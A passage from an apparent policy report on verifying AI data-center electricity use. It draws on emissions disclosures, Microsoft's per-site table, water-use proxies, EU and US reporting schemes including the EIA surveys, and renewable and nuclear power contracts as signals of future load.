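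The emissions figures can't be reliably converted into megawatts. Part of Microsoft's calculation multiplies its spending by a supplier's emissions per dollar, so a rise in prices can look like a rise in construction. Leasing also distorts the figure, because the landlord buys the building and the tenant buys only the servers. Amazon's category also includes equipment for its delivery business.

### California's reporting law

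Estimating electricity use this way requires only an emissions figure, and a California law, SB 253, now requires one from many companies that had never published any. The law applies to US-based companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in total annual revenue, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). It covers both private and listed companies, which must report scope 1 and 2 emissions every year under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The protocol's guidance calls for both location-based and market-based figures.

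The first reports were due on November 10, 2026, three months later than planned. One day before the deadline, a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge by business groups. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court let the scope 1 and 2 requirements stand but held that the scope 3 requirement, due to start in 2027, probably violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The scope 3 reports are on hold. Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026) notes that California could still appeal to the Supreme Court.

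The law covers about 2,500 companies, including the big AI developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published a carbon report before the deadline. Marketplace's article, published six days after the deadline, doesn't mention a filing from either company, so it is unclear whether they have complied.

Developers' filings would probably leave out the electricity for computing they rent. That electricity counts toward the cloud company's total, so for the developer those emissions are scope 3, the part of the law that the court blocked. A developer's scope 1 and 2 emissions would cover its offices and any data centers it runs itself. Those figures would still be useful as developers start to operate their own sites, because a new 500 MW data center on a grid at 0.30 tonnes per MWh would add as much as 1.3 million tonnes a year for a company that previously had only offices to report.

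### The proposed change to scope 2

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol opened a public consultation in October 2025 on new scope 2 rules, with a final standard planned for 2027. The main proposal would change the market-based method, which now lets a company match a year's consumption with a year's worth of certificates, whatever the time of day. A certificate would count only if the plant generated the electricity in the same hour as the company used it, on a grid that could have delivered it there.

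Hourly matching would affect data centers more than most buyers because they draw power all night. Under the current rules, an owner can buy enough solar certificates to report zero market-based emissions for a steady 100 MW load. If the solar farm generates for ten hours a day, hourly matching would leave at least the other 14 hours, or 58% of the electricity, in the emissions figure. Market-based totals would rise at many companies with no change in their load, much as Microsoft's did when it gave up spot certificates. The totals still could not be used to work back to electricity use, because a company could lower them with contracts or batteries.

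The proposal would also have companies use more precise location-based factors, by area and by hour, where the data exist. This would make it harder for outsiders to reproduce the factor a company had used, but the problem is smaller for a data center with a steady load, because its emission factor is close to the grid's annual average. Verifiers could benefit more from the records behind the calculation. To match certificates by the hour, a company has to know how much electricity it used on each grid in each hour, so a verifier with access to those records could read the load directly instead of working back from emissions.

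## Placing the load at particular sites

A verifier can't tell from a company-wide total which sites to inspect. In July 2026, Microsoft published electricity and water use by location for the first time, in the same fact sheet as its company total. The table lists 29 locations and covers the year to June 2025.

Boydton, Virginia, used the most electricity, at 3,113,847 MWh, an average load of 355 MW. Des Moines follows at 246 MW, then San Antonio at 164 MW and Quincy, Washington, at 158 MW. The eight largest locations account for 80% of the electricity in the table.

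S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) gives an average PUE of 1.17 for Microsoft's data centers worldwide. At that ratio, Boydton's IT equipment averaged about 304 MW. Boydton may be better or worse than average, and a PUE anywhere from 1.1 to 1.25 would give 284 to 323 MW. (For the whole company, 1.17 gives about 3.5 GW of IT power, inside the range of 3.3 to 3.6 GW that other companies' ratios suggested.)

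Boydton's capacity is less certain. If the site used 60–80% of its capacity on average, as Epoch AI estimates for whole sites, it could draw between 440 and 590 MW at full power. An analyst with only the table can't narrow that range much.

Each row in Microsoft's table covers a metropolitan area or a regional cluster, and Microsoft doesn't give the number of buildings. The Boydton figure could cover one huge campus or several smaller ones. An inspector would still have to find the buildings around Chicago or Phoenix. Some rows may be estimates, but Microsoft doesn't mark which.

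The table covers only one year, so it gives no growth rate for any location. Applying Microsoft's company-wide growth correction of 1.112 would put Boydton at about 395 MW in June 2025. That is probably too high if the company was growing mainly at newer sites, and too low if it was expanding Boydton faster than the rest. The next edition should settle the question for that year.

### The electricity without a location

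The table covers only data centers that Microsoft owns, so its 29 rows add up to 15,931,489 MWh, or 43% of Microsoft's electricity. The other 57% is 21.1 TWh, an average load of 2.4 GW. Offices and labs probably account for about 0.1 GW of that. Nearly all the rest must be in data centers that Microsoft rents, whose locations it does not publish.

Microsoft publishes electricity use by region, so an analyst can subtract the listed locations' use from each regional total. The table below counts Australia and New Zealand with Asia, and Mexico with Latin America.

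| Region | Company total | At listed locations | Share with a location | Average load without a location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 20.90 TWh | 11.68 TWh | 56% | 1.05 GW |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 9.98 TWh | 3.54 TWh | 36% | 0.73 GW |
| Asia | 5.49 TWh | 0.70 TWh | 13% | 0.55 GW |
| Latin America | 0.66 TWh | 0.01 TWh | 1% | 0.07 GW |
| World | 37.03 TWh | 15.93 TWh | 43% | 2.41 GW |

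Microsoft's disclosure is much more useful for the United States than for Asia. It lists no locations in Japan, India, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Africa or the Middle East. Under the table's rules, any data centers Microsoft ran there were rented, still in testing or too small to list.

The regional totals limit how much unlisted load there can be in each region. If they are right, Microsoft's unlisted sites in Asia averaged no more than about 0.55 GW. That is still enough for several very large AI clusters, and the fact sheet would not help a verifier choose which country to search.

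S&P Global describes leasing from wholesale landlords as a growing part of Microsoft's strategy, so future editions of Microsoft's table might cover a smaller share of the company's load.

Microsoft also omitted some locations it owns, which together make up less than 1% of its owned data centers' electricity and water use. One percent of the electricity is an average load of about 18 MW, three times what Scher and Thiergart estimate for a cluster of 5,000 H100s. The omitted sites are probably tiny, since the table includes Querétaro, in Mexico, at 0.7 MW. But Microsoft gives no cut-off for a single location, so a reader can't rule out one omitted site of several megawatts.

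Local planning records are another way to find rented buildings, but they may not name the company that will use them. *Transparency*, a policy guide from the US research institute AI Now, notes that some developers apply for permits before they have a tenant and that others may apply through shell companies. Nondisclosure agreements also stop local officials from sharing details of a deal with the public. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had signed one. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it.

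### Atlanta and the cost of delay

Microsoft's Atlanta row lists 11,718 MWh, an average load of 1.3 MW. After overhead, that would power fewer than 1,000 H100s. Microsoft has since opened an AI campus in the Atlanta area, which the table does not include.

A campus drawing a steady 300 MW would take only 39 hours to use the 11,718 MWh reported for Atlanta. So no campus of that size ran there for long during the reporting year, at least in a building that Microsoft owned and had put into service. The figure is very weak evidence about Atlanta's load at the end of 2026.

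Suppose a 300 MW campus opened on January 1, 2026, and ran at full power from the first day. Microsoft's next table, for the year to June 2026, would include only six months of its electricity. Averaged over the full year, that would be 149 MW. If Microsoft again takes a year to publish, that figure would appear in mid-2027, and the first figure close to 300 MW would appear in mid-2028.

The table also excludes electricity used in commissioning, the testing of new equipment before it enters service, so a site can draw substantial power for a while without the table showing it. This is a drawback for a verifier, because testing may be the earliest stage at which a new data center's electricity use stands out.

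Other rows besides Atlanta are probably outdated too. The table ends in June 2025, and S&P Global reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors the company had added 31 data centers across five continents in the quarter to June 2026.

Old figures are more useful for large sites than for small ones. Data centers are expensive and rarely shut down soon after opening, so Boydton's 355 MW is good evidence that a very large site is still there. A row listing 1 or 2 MW could describe either a small data center that will stay small or the first building of a huge campus.

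### Water as a substitute for electricity

When a company publishes its water use but not its electricity use, an analyst might try to estimate the second from the first. Microsoft's table lists both, so analysts can use it to test this method.

The 29 locations together withdrew 4,717 million liters of water, or about 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour. An analyst who knew only that average and each location's withdrawals would estimate a location's load by dividing its withdrawals by the average. The table below compares these estimates with the actual loads.

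| Location | Water per kWh | Actual average load | Load estimated from water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | 0.01 liters | 149 MW | 7 MW |
| Boydton | 0.12 liters | 355 MW | 140 MW |
| San Antonio | 0.29 liters | 164 MW | 162 MW |
| Quincy | 0.94 liters | 158 MW | 498 MW |
| Phoenix | 1.03 liters | 109 MW | 378 MW |
| Jakarta | 3.79 liters | 2.5 MW | 32 MW |

Estimating each site's electricity use from its water use, at the average rate of water per kilowatt-hour, would be almost exactly right for San Antonio, but only because that site's rate happens to be near the average. The method would miss over 95% of Dublin's load and put Quincy's at more than three times its actual level. It would also rank the sites incorrectly, because Boydton uses the most electricity but is only fifth in water use.

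Climate explains some of the variation, since hot places need more cooling, but not all of it. Quincy and East Wenatchee are both in central Washington, yet Quincy withdraws more than five times as much water per kilowatt-hour. The most likely reason is that they use different cooling equipment. Some systems evaporate water to remove heat, while others recirculate it or rely on outside air. An analyst would have to know which kind a site uses before estimating its electricity use from its water withdrawals.

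Calculating a site's electricity use from its water withdrawals may be circular. Where Microsoft lacks primary water data, it estimates withdrawals from the site's electricity use and type of cooling, so working backward would only recover the electricity figure Microsoft started with.

The ratio can also be misleading at small sites, because Microsoft counts all the water brought to a site, whatever its purpose. A nearly empty data center can have a high ratio because its staff and grounds use water. This may partly explain the 3.79 liters at Jakarta and the almost 3 liters at Querétaro.

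Water withdrawals give a better estimate of electricity use for a whole company than for a single site, because differences between sites partly cancel. Microsoft withdrew 13,266 million liters company-wide. Dividing that by the unrounded ratio for its listed sites, about 0.30 liters per kilowatt-hour, gives 44.8 TWh, 21% more electricity than the company used. The ratio comes from data centers Microsoft owns, but the total also includes offices and rented buildings, which together withdrew about 0.41 liters per kilowatt-hour.

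The estimate of Amazon's electricity use based on its water use may have a similar flaw. The two cases differ somewhat because Amazon's water total covers only data centers, but an error in the same direction as Microsoft's would explain why the water-based estimate for Amazon was so much higher than the emissions-based one.

Water use could be more informative as a series of annual figures for one site than as a single year's figure. If a data center kept the same cooling system and its water use doubled over two years with similar weather, a verifier would have good reason to ask whether its load had doubled too.

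### Facility reporting in Europe

In voluntary tables like Microsoft's, the company chooses which sites to include and what format to use. Reporting required by law can cover rented buildings and companies that publish nothing voluntarily.

Since 2024, the European Union has required data centers of 500 kW and above to report their energy use. That threshold is low enough to include a site with roughly 300 H100s. *Building Accurate Energy-Use Statistics for Data Centers* (Wang, Han and Wei, 2025) lists total energy consumption, the share of renewable energy and cooling efficiency among the required figures. Data centers that serve defence and civil protection are exempt.

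The threshold matters less to a verifier because the results are hard to check. Wang and colleagues describe European reporting as largely statistical and after the fact, with data often in coarse categories. The records lack consistent facility identifiers and have no direct link to electricity meters. An outsider can use such data to see trends across the industry, but not to confirm the load of one building or notice that another is missing.

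Wang and colleagues propose that each facility's record include its rated IT power, cooling type, number of racks and floor area, and a link to its electricity meter readings. An auditor could then compare what an operator reported with what the grid delivered. They want this check because some operators may underreport when they face high costs or pressure from regulators. An AI agreement would give operators another reason to underreport.

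Rules also differ within Europe. Wang and colleagues identify the Netherlands as having strict zoning and mandatory requirements, while many other EU countries impose no comparable obligations. Microsoft's table lists 1,291,170 MWh of electricity use for its Dutch location, Hollands Kroon, an average load of 147 MW. A Dutch regulator with meter records could confirm or correct that figure.

Two large grid companies serve most of China, which should make a common register easier to build, but Wang and colleagues found that the country has put few such schemes into practice. Several agencies oversee data centers, and grid companies often become involved only when a site needs a connection. They then rely on the operator's declared power demand, without details such as the number of racks or the type of cooling.

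### Facility reporting in the United States

US companies have mostly decided for themselves how much detail to publish. Maksimov's *Information Is Power*, a policy paper on data-center transparency, cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators of AI data centers. The review found that only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company's, and only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used. Google's latest report also gives a separate total for its data centers' electricity use.

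The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) is trying again to collect the data itself. In March 2026 it launched voluntary pilot surveys in three areas: Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. EIA identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and planned to ask each about the energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling of at least one site. Because a company with 20 data centers might describe only one, EIA can use the pilots to test the questionnaire but not to calculate a regional total.

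The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a national survey of data centers on November 27, 2026. The new annual form, EIA-872, would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). One megawatt is enough for about 670 H100s, at Patel and Nishball's estimate of 1.5 kW of IT power per chip. EIA expects 1,400 respondents and plans to begin in 2027, collecting data for the previous year. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form still needs federal approval.

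According to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), the proposal treats a campus as a data center when its buildings share power and cooling, and also covers clearly separate data-center areas within larger buildings. This is a better unit for a verifier than Microsoft's metropolitan areas because it is a physical site that inspectors could visit.

EIA didn't specify in its notice whether companies would have to answer the survey. Its administrator had earlier told two senators that the pilots would help shape a mandatory national survey, but Maksimov points out that this was only a statement of intent, which changes in leadership, priorities or budget could undo. If the survey is voluntary and has the same 18% response rate as EIA's earlier pilot, EIA would receive only about 250 of the 1,400 responses.

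Even a complete survey would not provide a public list of sites, because EIA would publish only aggregate figures under a federal law that protects the confidentiality of statistical data. A verifier would need separate legal access to the individual answers, or would have to collect the same information under the AI agreement.

Aggregate survey totals could still reveal errors in outside estimates. The 403 large U.S. data centers that Guidi and colleagues studied use roughly 82 TWh a year, or an average of 23 MW each, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). EIA's survey would include many smaller sites, so its total for the same period should be higher. A lower total would suggest either that the outside estimate was too high or that respondents had left out a lot of electricity.

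Congress has created another source of data. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act became law on December 3, 2026 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). According to 商傳媒, the act requires EIA to add computing loads to Form 861, its existing survey of electricity companies. Under the version that the Senate passed, utilities must report the electricity they sell to data centers separately from their other sales (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026).

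That would produce totals by utility, which are less precise than site data. But in a rural area where one company owns the only large data center, a utility's total could come close to revealing that site's consumption. Around Ashburn, Virginia, where Microsoft is one of many operators, the total would reveal little about any single company.

Large sites may also appear in a separate register. 商傳媒 reports that federal regulators have approved a requirement for utilities in PJM, a grid that serves much of the eastern United States, to list customers of 50 MW or more. A cluster of 5,000 H100s would fall below that threshold, but a campus the size of Boydton should meet it.

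Some states have considered going further. AI Now Institute describes a California bill, AB 1577, that would require monthly reports to a state agency on energy use, water use, waste heat and on-site generation as a condition of a permit. Virginia legislators introduced a bill in 2025 to create a statewide clearinghouse for data-center information, funded by developers. Monthly figures would shorten the delay that makes Microsoft's Atlanta row misleading, if the state published them promptly and listed each site separately.

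The two federal surveys could be most useful to a verifier who compared them. Operators would report their electricity use on Form EIA-872, and utilities would report their sales to data centers on Form 861. If utilities in an area reported selling 5 TWh to data centers over a year and operators there reported using only 4 TWh from the grid, the missing 1 TWh would equal an average load of 114 MW. The gap might come from sites below the 1 MW threshold, different reporting periods or a utility's mistake in classifying a customer, but the verifier would know which area to investigate. The comparison would miss a data center that generated all its own power and didn't respond to EIA, because neither survey would record its electricity use.

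## What renewable power contracts show about future load

Electricity totals and surveys describe power that data centers have already used. A company may sign a power purchase agreement (PPA) before either the power plant or the data center exists, so the contract can come years before the load. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had contracts for 40 GW of renewable capacity, more than nine times its average load in the year to June 2025. Most of that difference has ordinary explanations, and an analyst has to account for them before treating a contract as a sign of future load.

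### How the contracts work

In a physical PPA, the buyer takes ownership of the electricity:

1. The plant's owner delivers the output to an agreed point on the grid.
2. The buyer pays a fixed price for each megawatt-hour and usually receives the energy certificates as well.
3. A utility or electricity retailer carries the power to the data center for a fee, and supplies the rest when the plant produces too little.

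Where only the local utility may sell electricity to customers, it can buy a plant's power and resell it. Nevada's regulators approved such an arrangement in 2025. The utility NV Energy will buy 115 MW from a planned geothermal plant and resell it to Google, according to S&P Global.

In a virtual PPA, the plant sells its electricity into the wholesale market at the going price and delivers none of it to the buyer, according to Electrek. The plant and the buyer then settle the difference between the market price and a fixed "strike price" in cash.

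- If the market price is $25, the farm earns $1,500 from the market and the buyer pays it another $900.
- If the market price is $70, the farm earns $4,200 from the market and pays the buyer $1,800.

The farm ends up with $2,400 either way, and this steady income helps its owner borrow the money to build it. The buyer usually gets the certificates and some protection against high electricity prices. It buys electricity for its data centers separately, from local suppliers.

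The payments in a virtual PPA depend on the plant's output and the market price, but not on how much electricity the buyer uses. They would be the same even if the buyer canceled the data center it had planned. The contract is therefore evidence of the electricity the company expected to need, or of its climate policy, not of existing load.

### Why the plant can be far from the data center

The plant in a virtual PPA doesn't have to be on the same grid as the data center. A company with data centers in Virginia can sign a virtual PPA with a solar farm in Texas, where the main grid is largely separate from the one that serves Virginia. Current accounting rules let the company use certificates from the Texas farm to cover the electricity it uses in Virginia.

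The locations of Amazon's renewable power contracts are a poor guide to where its data centers are. According to S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026), about 60% of Amazon's tracked solar and wind capacity is in the United States, compared with 86% of the IT capacity in data centers it built itself. An analyst who assumed that load followed contracts would place about 40% of Amazon's load abroad instead of 14%. The foreign share may be somewhat higher than 14%, because that figure excludes rented data centers. Spain alone has more than 3.9 GW of Amazon's solar and wind capacity, partly because conditions there are good for solar power.

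Google's contracts have the opposite problem in Asia. New Project Media reports that Google has contracts for over 29 GW in North America and over 4 GW in Europe, which leaves less than 2 GW of its nearly 35 GW for the rest of the world. Yet Google runs data centers in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan, where land for solar and wind farms is scarce. Some of Microsoft's contracts are too scattered to show where its data-center load will grow. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes agreements for up to 1.5 GW of small projects in about 100 communities across 20 US states.

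Contracts that go through a local utility are better evidence of location. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026) lists several that Google signed for particular data centers, including one with Entergy Arkansas for 600 MW of solar power and 350 MW of batteries, and one with Xcel Energy for up to 1.9 GW of wind, solar and storage to support a site in Minnesota. These contracts show the state and the utility, but not the site's load. If the Arkansas solar farm ran at a quarter of its rated power, it would average 150 MW, but the data center could draw much more or much less.

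### From nameplate capacity to average output

Deal announcements usually give nameplate capacity, the most a plant can produce. Solar farms produce nothing at night and wind farms depend on the weather, so an analyst has to multiply by the capacity factor, the share of that maximum the plant actually produces over a year:

average output = nameplate capacity × capacity factor

American solar farms typically have a capacity factor of about 25% and wind farms about 33%, compared with more than 90% for nuclear plants. For a mixed portfolio of wind and solar, 30% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, Microsoft's 40 GW would produce an average of 12 GW once every plant was running.

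Companies' own figures can be used to check the 30% capacity factor. Microsoft executives Nakagawa and Walsh equate the 40 GW with the electricity needs of about 10 million American homes in *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*. At 10,791 kilowatt-hours a year per home, that is 108 TWh, which implies a capacity factor of 31%. Amazon reports 42 GW of capacity and 131 TWh of annual production, which implies 36% if both figures cover the same plants. Its portfolio includes nuclear power, which raises the average.

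Google's figures are harder to use. Brandt compares the 12 GW that Google signed in 2025 with the electricity use of Greece, about 48 TWh a year, which implies a capacity factor of 46%. Solar farms, the largest part of Google's portfolio, can't reach that, although good wind farms can. Nuclear and hydroelectric deals explain some of the difference, and the comparison with Greece may be only approximate.

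Brandt also equates Google's nearly 35 GW with over 28 million American homes. According to a footnote, this assumes constant generation all year, a capacity factor of 100%. A reader who compared the companies by number of homes would think Google's portfolio was almost three times as large as Microsoft's, when it is smaller. At a capacity factor of 30%, Google's 35 GW would supply about 8.5 million homes.

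The total also includes energy storage agreements and other deals that give Google certificates. If Google counts both the solar and the batteries in the Arkansas contract, it adds 950 MW to the total, but only the 600 MW of solar generates power. S&P Global finds that physical and virtual PPAs make up 90% of the Google portfolio it tracks. Leaving out the other 10% would reduce the expected average output from 10.5 GW to about 9.5 GW.

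Solar capacity can also be stated in direct current (DC), which is the panels' rating, or in alternating current (AC), which is the most the farm can send to the grid. The DC figure is usually higher. For example, a farm with 130 MW of panels that can deliver 100 MW and averages 25 MW has a capacity factor of 25% on its AC rating but only 19% on its DC rating. The research firm BloombergNEF counts solar in DC, according to TaiyangNews' *US Corporations Led Clean Power Buying In 2023*, so applying an AC capacity factor to its figure for such a farm would overstate the output by 30%.

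### Why Microsoft's contracts exceed its load

The expected average output of Microsoft's contracted plants, 12 GW, is almost three times the company's average load of 4.2 GW in the year to June 2025. Plants that aren't running yet account for most of the gap. Nakagawa and Walsh report that 19 GW of the 40 GW of contracted capacity was running, with the rest due over the next five years. At a 30% capacity factor, the running plants would average 5.7 GW.

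The two figures also have different dates. The portfolio figures are for the end of December 2025, a year after the middle of the period that the 4.2 GW covers. If Microsoft's electricity use kept growing at 24% a year, its load had reached about 5.2 GW by then, and the gap was only 0.5 GW.

Some of the remaining output covers electricity that Microsoft doesn't use. Microsoft says it sets aside part of its renewable purchases to reduce its scope 3 emissions. In one version of its accounts, renewable electricity lowers the emissions from customers' use of its products by about 1.0 million tonnes. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, that reduction would take 2.5 TWh a year, or 0.3 GW of average output. A company can therefore sign a PPA to cover the electricity its customers' game consoles use rather than to supply a data center.

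These corrections nearly close the gap, but the match is partly luck. The running plants would average 4.8 GW at a capacity factor of 25% and 6.7 GW at 35%. The calculation is good evidence that Microsoft's running contracts roughly match its load, but it is too imprecise to reveal a hidden load of several hundred megawatts.

If Microsoft's load kept growing at 24% a year, it would reach 12 GW in late 2029. Microsoft therefore seems to have already signed contracts for several years of growth, which makes it plausible that it expects to keep expanding quickly. The contracts are much weaker evidence of when its load will reach 12 GW, because Microsoft can sign more if it grows faster and wait for its load to catch up if it grows more slowly.

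### Whether signings have predicted load

One way to test PPAs as a forecast is to compare a year's signings with how much the company's average load grew afterward. The table converts signings to average output by assuming that output averages 30% of capacity. The signings are BloombergNEF's counts, reported by S&P Global for 2021 and by BloombergNEF for 2022 and 2023. The table measures Microsoft's load growth from the fiscal year that ended in the year of signing. Google's figures cover its data centers.

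| Company and year | Signed | Expected average output | Load growth after two years | After three years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | 6.15 GW | 1.8 GW | 1.1 GW | 1.8 GW | 2.7 GW |
| Microsoft, 2022 | 1.3 GW | 0.4 GW | 1.3 GW | 2.2 GW | Not yet published |
| Google, 2022 | 1.6 GW | 0.5 GW | Over 1.1 GW | Over 2.4 GW | Not yet published |
| Google, 2023 | 1.0 GW | 0.3 GW | 2.0 GW | Not yet published | Not yet published |

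The renewable power Microsoft contracted for in 2021 almost exactly matches the growth in its load over the next three years. In 2022 it contracted for about a fifth as much, but its load grew by more over the following three years than in the three years after 2021. An analyst relying on the 2022 figure would have expected Microsoft's growth to slow sharply. Google's figures would have been just as misleading.

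Missing deals can't easily explain the failure. BloombergNEF's database covers only deals that companies disclose or submit to it, so it may have missed some of Microsoft's. But to match the later growth, Microsoft would have had to sign about 7 GW in 2022, more than five times the recorded amount.

Meta's signings were steadier and matched its load growth more closely. The 4.8 GW it signed in 2021 and 2022 would generate an average of 1.4 GW, and its load grew by about 1.3 GW between 2020 and 2024. Amazon doesn't publish a time series of its electricity use, so its signings can't be compared with its load growth.

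A company's whole portfolio is a better guide to its load than one year's signings. The next table compares each company's contracts at about the end of 2023 with its latest average load. The Google and Microsoft portfolios are estimates that subtract later signings from later totals. The Google estimate subtracts the 8 GW signed in 2024, as reported in SDG News' *Google's 2025 Environmental Report Reveals AI-Driven Climate Impact Amid Soaring Energy Demand* (2025). For Microsoft, MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Environmental Sustainability Report 2025 Reveals Tech Giants Achievments in Clean Energy* gives a total of 34 GW, including 19 GW added in 2024. Meta reported its own total.

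| Company | Contracts, about end of 2023 | Expected average output | Later average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33.6 GW | 10.1 GW | About 7.7 GW in 2025, estimated from emissions |
| Google | About 15 GW | 4.5 GW | 5.0 GW in 2025 |
| Microsoft | About 15 GW | 4.5 GW | 4.2 GW in the year to June 2025 |
| Meta | 11.7 GW | 3.5 GW | 2.1 GW in 2024 |

Load estimates based on the portfolios correctly rank Amazon first and Meta last, and are within 10% of the load for Google and Microsoft. The estimate for Amazon is about 30% too high, partly because BloombergNEF counts solar capacity in DC. Meta's load figure is a year older than Google's, so the comparison overstates how much Meta's contracts exceeded its load.

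The fit between contracts and later load is much worse with an earlier starting date and a different count. Lenoir and Wilson (2026), analysts at S&P Global, put the four companies' contracts at about 135 GW in February 2026, more than 3.6 times the total three years earlier. The earlier total was no more than about 37 GW, which would generate 11 GW on average. By 2025 the four companies' load was nearly 20 GW, assuming Meta's stayed at its end-of-2024 level. An analyst in early 2023 who expected load to grow only to the average output of the existing contracts would have missed almost half of the 2025 load.

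At 30% of capacity, today's 135 GW would produce about 40 GW on average. The 17 GW of US nuclear capacity that Lenoir and Wilson count would run for most of the year, which raises the average to about 50 GW. That is two and a half times the 2025 load, but future load could be higher, because the companies can sign more contracts, or lower, because some plants will be late or never open.

### Delays and conflicting counts

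The time between signing a contract and generating power varies widely, so a data center can open before the solar farm its owner signed for, or long after it. Brandt's *Read Google's 10th annual Environmental Report* reports that more than 25 projects, totaling 2.5 GW, began operating for Google in 2024, some under contracts signed in 2019. PV Tech's *Corporate US clean energy procurement reached new high in 2022* reports that less than a third of the solar capacity US companies had contracted was operating at the end of 2022.

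Tax rules also affect when companies sign. S&P Global counted roughly 11 GW of clean-energy PPAs in the first eight weeks of 2026, when buyers and developers were working toward a July deadline for starting construction. A wave of deals before such a deadline may include contracts that companies would otherwise have signed later, so it is poor evidence of a sudden rise in expected load.

Published figures for how much clean power the companies have signed don't agree. BloombergNEF's *Corporate Clean Energy Buying Fell in 2025 After Nearly a Decade* (2026) attributes 49% of the year's 55.9 GW, or about 27 GW, to the four hyperscalers. Meta and Amazon account for 20.4 GW, which leaves about 7 GW for Google and Microsoft together, but Google alone reports over 12 GW. Google's broader definition, which includes storage, probably explains some of the difference, and undisclosed deals may explain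 more.

Microsoft's total shows how contracts disclosed late can look like new demand. By March 2025, S&P Global (2025) had tracked 19.9 GW of Microsoft contracts, more than half of it from a single 10.5 GW agreement with the developer Brookfield. Two months later, Microsoft reported 34 GW. Most of the difference must have been contracts that S&P Global had missed, because Microsoft's total grew by only 6 GW between that report and the end of 2025. Using a company's own figures for every date avoids this error, as long as the company keeps the same definition of what it counts.

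### What happens when climate targets change

Contracts track load mainly because all four hyperscalers say they match 100% of their yearly electricity use with renewable purchases. At a capacity factor of 30%, matching each gigawatt of average load takes 3.3 GW of renewable capacity. If a company lowered its target to 60%, it would need only 2 GW for the same load. It could then sign far fewer new contracts while its data centers kept growing.

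A stricter target made Microsoft's renewable supply grow much faster than its electricity use. The company aimed to match all its use with renewable energy by 2025 without spot certificates. Between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2025, the share it covered with long-term contracts, on-site generation and the renewable part of its grid supply rose from 59% to 100%. That supply grew by 166%, from 13.9 to 37.0 TWh, while its electricity use grew by 57%. An analyst who used renewable supply as a proxy for load would have estimated almost three times the true growth.

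Microsoft also has a target to match its data centers' electricity use hour by hour. Fortune (2026) reports that executives have considered shelving it. Hourly matching requires batteries, a more varied mix of plants or more total capacity, so Microsoft would probably contract more capacity for a given load if it kept the target than if it dropped it.

Other changes in strategy weaken the relation between contracts and future load. Google bought Intersect Power's data center and energy development business in the first half of 2026. When Google owns a plant, it can use the power without signing a PPA with an outside seller, so the public record of contracts may understate its plans. S&P Global (2025) expects hyperscalers to rely less on PPAs and invest more directly in power plants.

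Companies may also sign renewable contracts to offset data centers that run on fossil fuels. Caileen Gamache, a lawyer who negotiates PPAs, told S&P Global that PPAs with fossil-fuel plants had increased markedly, and that buyers might sign more virtual PPAs to compensate. A new gas-powered data center in one state could then appear in the renewable contract data only as a solar farm in another.

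### Where to read the contracts

Publicly traded developers describe their large contracts in securities filings. These filings often give a project's capacity, contract length and expected opening date, and later filings show whether the plant opened on time. They are the best public record for identifying delayed or canceled projects to remove from a company's total. But US rules let companies redact commercially sensitive terms, so the price is often missing, and some developers describe the buyer only as a large technology company. Privately owned developers may file nothing.

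The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity in most of the United States, publishes quarterly reports in which power sellers list each sale's buyer, dates, delivery area, quantity and price. If a technology company buys wholesale power directly under a physical PPA, its name or a subsidiary's should appear as the buyer. Google, for example, has had a subsidiary with permission to trade wholesale power since 2010.

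For a virtual PPA, FERC's reports usually show only the plant's sales to the regional grid operator. The technology company's cash payments don't appear because they aren't sales of electricity. When a utility buys from a plant and resells to a data center, the reports show the purchase but not the resale, because states regulate retail sales. The reports also leave out most sales within the main Texas grid, a serious omission for Amazon, which has about 35% of its US solar and wind capacity in Texas.

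Certificate registries record what plants generated. Each one-megawatt-hour certificate has a serial number, the plant's name and the month of generation. An analyst can count a plant's certificates to replace an assumed capacity factor with a measured one. If a 200 MW solar farm receives 36,000 certificates in a 30-day month, it averaged 50 MW, a capacity factor of 25%. A full year of certificates would average out seasonal differences in output.

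When a company uses a certificate to support a claim, it or its agent "retires" the certificate so that nobody can use it again. Some registries publish retirements, but a broker or utility may retire certificates without naming the client in the public record. Registries generally keep prices private. A retired certificate also doesn't show which data center used the electricity, or whether the company applied the certificate to its own electricity use or a supplier's.

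Google has begun buying certificates that also record the hour of generation. An auditor could use them to help check a claim of hourly matching, but would need Google's own meter readings too, because the certificates record the power plant's output and not the data center's load.

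## What nuclear power contracts show about future load

A nuclear reactor runs day and night at close to full power, so its output resembles a data center's load much more closely than a solar farm's does. An 835 MW reactor with a 90% capacity factor produces about 6.6 TWh a year, an average of 750 MW. A solar farm with the same nameplate capacity produces about 1.8 TWh, an average of 209 MW. A company needs about 1.1 GW of nuclear capacity to match each gigawatt of average load, compared with 3.3 GW of wind and solar.

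Converting nuclear capacity to average output also adds less error. Constellation, which owns the largest US nuclear fleet, had a capacity factor of 93% in a quarter with 86 days of planned refueling outages, according to Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* (2026). Using 93% instead of 90% raises the estimated output by only 3%.

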